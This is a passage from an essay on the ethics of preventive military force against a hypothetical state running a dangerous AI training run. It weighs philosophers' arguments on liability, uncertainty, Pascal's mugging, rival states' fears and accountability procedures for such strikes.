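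If, as in the earlier figures, each sound strike saves a net 14 million expected lives and each mistaken one loses 10 million, the licence does more harm than good once governments make more than seven mistaken strikes for every five sound ones. Governments that are frightened, or that want an excuse to attack an old enemy, could easily do worse than that.

Luban accepts a narrower rule, which permits preventive force against a militaristic state that favours violence, has a record of it and is building up the means to do serious harm. The gravity of the threat must come from the target's own deliberate acts. State H has no violent record, and although it would start the training run deliberately, any loss of control would be an accident, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it. The rule would fit much better if H planned to conquer its neighbours.

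Even a narrow exception can look broad to others. Shue (2005), a political philosopher, read Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy, though Luban had rejected a general right to preventive war. Defenders of an AI exception can reply that theirs is easier to contain, because a limit in FLOP is much clearer than a phrase such as "rogue state". That is an advantage, but exceeding the limit shows only that a training run is large. The coalition would still have to judge whether the run was dangerous enough to justify an attack.

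Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, judges wars by their consequences and thinks preventive war can be right in exceptional cases, although he considers the invasion of Iraq wrong and Bush's policy on preventive war too broad.

### People who have not yet done wrong

Even if a coalition could solve the problem of misuse, McMahan would still object that a strike may kill people who have done nothing to lose their protection. He compares preventive war with imprisoning people before they commit a crime. Protecting the public isn't a good enough reason to lock up an innocent person. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, argues that a person becomes liable to punishment only by doing something wrong, and uses the same principle to explain why classical writers were wary of preventive defence.

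Courts punish conspirators before they hurt anyone. McMahan thinks this supports his view, since the conspirators have already committed a wrong by making the plan. He also accepts that a firm intention to attack can make someone liable. But according to the Mises Review, he thinks the evidence for an intention is almost always too weak, because nobody can detect intentions directly. Another problem is that even if a leader's secret plan were known for certain, his soldiers might know nothing about it.

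For State H, the strength of this objection depends on when the coalition attacks. If H's leaders are running a system that they know might kill everyone, they are already doing something wrong. If they have only bought chips, almost everything they have done, other governments have done too. But an attack usually works better before training starts, which is also when the people it might kill have the strongest complaint.

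In *The Problem with Prevention* (2007), the philosopher David Rodin rejects both of the usual defences of preventive war. He argues that it is not self-defence, because the target is not yet committing the wrong that would make it liable to attack. He also argues that it cannot be justified by its consequences, because nobody can predict the effects of a war well enough to know that it will do more good than harm. In the table above, small changes in the guessed numbers reverse the answer, which supports his second point.

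Rodin's second point is also a problem for those who would wait. If nobody can predict the effects of a strike, the effects of leaving H alone may be just as hard to predict. But an attack is certain to do some damage, while the danger it is meant to avert may not exist, so most people would expect the attacking government to carry the burden of proof.

Many philosophers, including McMahan, accept that killing an innocent person can be right if it prevents a much greater harm. A raid that killed 200 people and saved 24 million expected lives would pass almost any version of this test. But the raid might also start a nuclear war, whose victims would be innocent too. Counting those expected deaths, the raid saves only 2.4 expected lives for each one lost. That is a better ratio than Posner would require, but the harm prevented is hardly "much greater" than the harm done. If the ratio had to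 be ten to one, the chance of nuclear war would have to be below about 0.5 per cent.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

When the calculation includes 80 trillion future people, the strike appears worthwhile even if H's programme has only a 1 in 2.4 million chance of causing extinction, assuming that nuclear war could not cause it too. Almost any laboratory might pose that much risk. A government could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a virus research centre, a particle accelerator or a rival's AI company, and nobody could prove that the danger was smaller.

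Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet appears to have the higher expected value.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and Bostrom's 2002 exception applied where doing nothing would lead to catastrophe "with high probability", so neither bases his case for force on a tiny probability. The objection is a problem for anyone who thinks the risk is very small but wants to bomb H anyway because the stakes are so large.

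A rule that ignored dangers below some probability, such as one in a thousand, would block the worst abuses. Although the cutoff would be arbitrary and several small dangers could add up to a large one, a coalition has a practical reason to set a cutoff. When the chance that H will destroy the world is as small as one in a million, the coalition cannot tell whether a strike is just as likely to destroy it in some way nobody foresaw.

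### Rivals with the same argument

McMahan notes that the Bush administration gave three main reasons to fear Iraq: it had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and threatened the United States. Critics replied that Iraq could have said similar things about the United States. The administration could have answered that only unjust threats count, but citizens of most countries believe that their own country's threats are just and all others are unjust.

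The same problem is worse for AI, because the countries most likely to lead a coalition also own the most chips. Katzke and Futerman point out that Americans have given China and Russia reasons to fear an American superintelligence project. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival might attack American data centres with cyber operations, conventional bombs or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that a limited attack would not lead to a full nuclear war.

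Governments would probably disagree about when they were in danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a country's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its deterrent might act quickly in a crisis.

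Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. A public doctrine of preventive strikes could give rival governments the same fear, which is why Shue asks whether such a policy makes even the country that adopts it safer.

The leading countries could reduce this fear by limiting themselves first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the chance of preventive war by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their existence, even if AI gave it the power to. The paper presents this as an option worth weighing against others, not necessarily the best one. A coalition could do the equivalent by stopping its own large training runs and letting outsiders verify that it had stopped.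 H could not then justify a strike on the coalition's data centres by pointing to similar work there, though the coalition's warplanes would still give H reason to worry.

### Judges before and after

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a procedure to address several of these objections. A government that wants to attack must first make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It must also agree to let an impartial body examine the case afterwards. The attacker faces a penalty if its evidence was false or its force excessive, as does any state that blocked an attack that turns out to have been necessary.

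The attacker could pay money into a neutral account in advance, so that it could not later refuse to compensate the victim. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement in 1981 to settle claims after the hostage crisis. A coalition that wanted to bomb State H could deposit the $1.6 billion that H's chips are worth and a larger sum for deaths and other damage. If its leaders would not risk that much on their evidence, other governments would have good reason to doubt that evidence.

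Buchanan and Keohane also try to stop a permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing an investigation of itself. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigators and their report as procedural. If a permanent member still vetoed the attack, the government proposing it could take its evidence to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own reviews before and after the attack.

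This fallback fits the MIRI plan badly, because China would be one of the coalition's two founders but would have no seat among the democracies. It also removes the safeguard of the veto, which the political scientist Inis Claude compared to an electrical fuse because it blocks action that could start a war between great powers. If Russia vetoed a strike on H because H was its ally, a vote by democracies might make the strike more legitimate, but it would not make a nuclear war less likely.

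In the earlier example, H starts a 58-day run in two weeks, so the scheme would have about ten weeks to work. The Council can move faster than that, but it often doesn't. President Bush took his case against Iraq to the UN on 12 September 2002, and the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which demanded new inspections, on 8 November. That took 57 days, one day less than H's run, and the members still did not agree on whether the resolution allowed force.

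The procedure could be quicker if the judges, the standard of evidence and the deposits were ready before any crisis. The coalition's experts could then present their evidence in the first week, H could reply in the second, and the judges could decide by the fourth. That would still leave time to try an offer or cut off H's electricity before bombing. No such procedure would be fast enough to stop a run that only had to pass the MIRI limit.

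In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane propose that states agree in advance to let others intervene on their territory in certain circumstances. This would save time in dealing with a party that broke its promises, but it wouldn't give the coalition authority over H, which as a holdout has not agreed to such intervention.

Investigators reviewing the attack afterwards could establish whether the building held 50,000 chips and whether H was training a large model, much as the Iraq Survey Group established that Iraq had no stockpiles. But they could not establish whether the model would have killed everyone. Penalties could therefore discourage lies about chips but not exaggerated estimates of danger. And if a state wrongly blocked a strike and the model then killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalize that state.

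Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting gives governments better information but weaker options. Britain and France had more reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, but by 1939 he would be much harder to stop. Under Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, governments must still choose between acting early and waiting, but they are penalized if they choose wrongly. That penalty is missing from both Bostrom's paper and a leader's private calculation.

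### Where the defenders of an exception agree

The people who would sometimes allow preventive force differ in philosophy and politics, but their conditions for it overlap. Bostrom and Scher and colleagues want governments to try persuasion first, and McMahan lists the same condition. They would limit force to what removes the danger, and Scher and colleagues add that it should stop once the danger is gone. Most of them also think the case for force depends on having no equally good chance to act later.

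They also want strong evidence of a very grave danger. In Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the political scientist Michael Doyle discusses when preventive war could be right and how the law might change to allow it. He proposes weighing how deadly a threat is, how likely it is, whether the response would be necessary and proportionate, and whether either side is breaking the law. H would have an advantage over its attackers on the legal test, since it has broken no treaty limit on AI.

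The defenders disagree most about who should decide. Bostrom would let a powerful nation act alone if it had to, and the MIRI draft allows any party to do so, whereas Buchanan and Keohane insist on an institution that can punish the attacker. None of them specifies how probable the catastrophe must be. On the figures used here, a strike would be expected to save lives on balance once the chance of extinction exceeds 0.42 per cent. Few people would call that the "high probability" Bostrom had in mind, so a government that relied on this arithmetic alone would claim a much wider right to attack than he defended.
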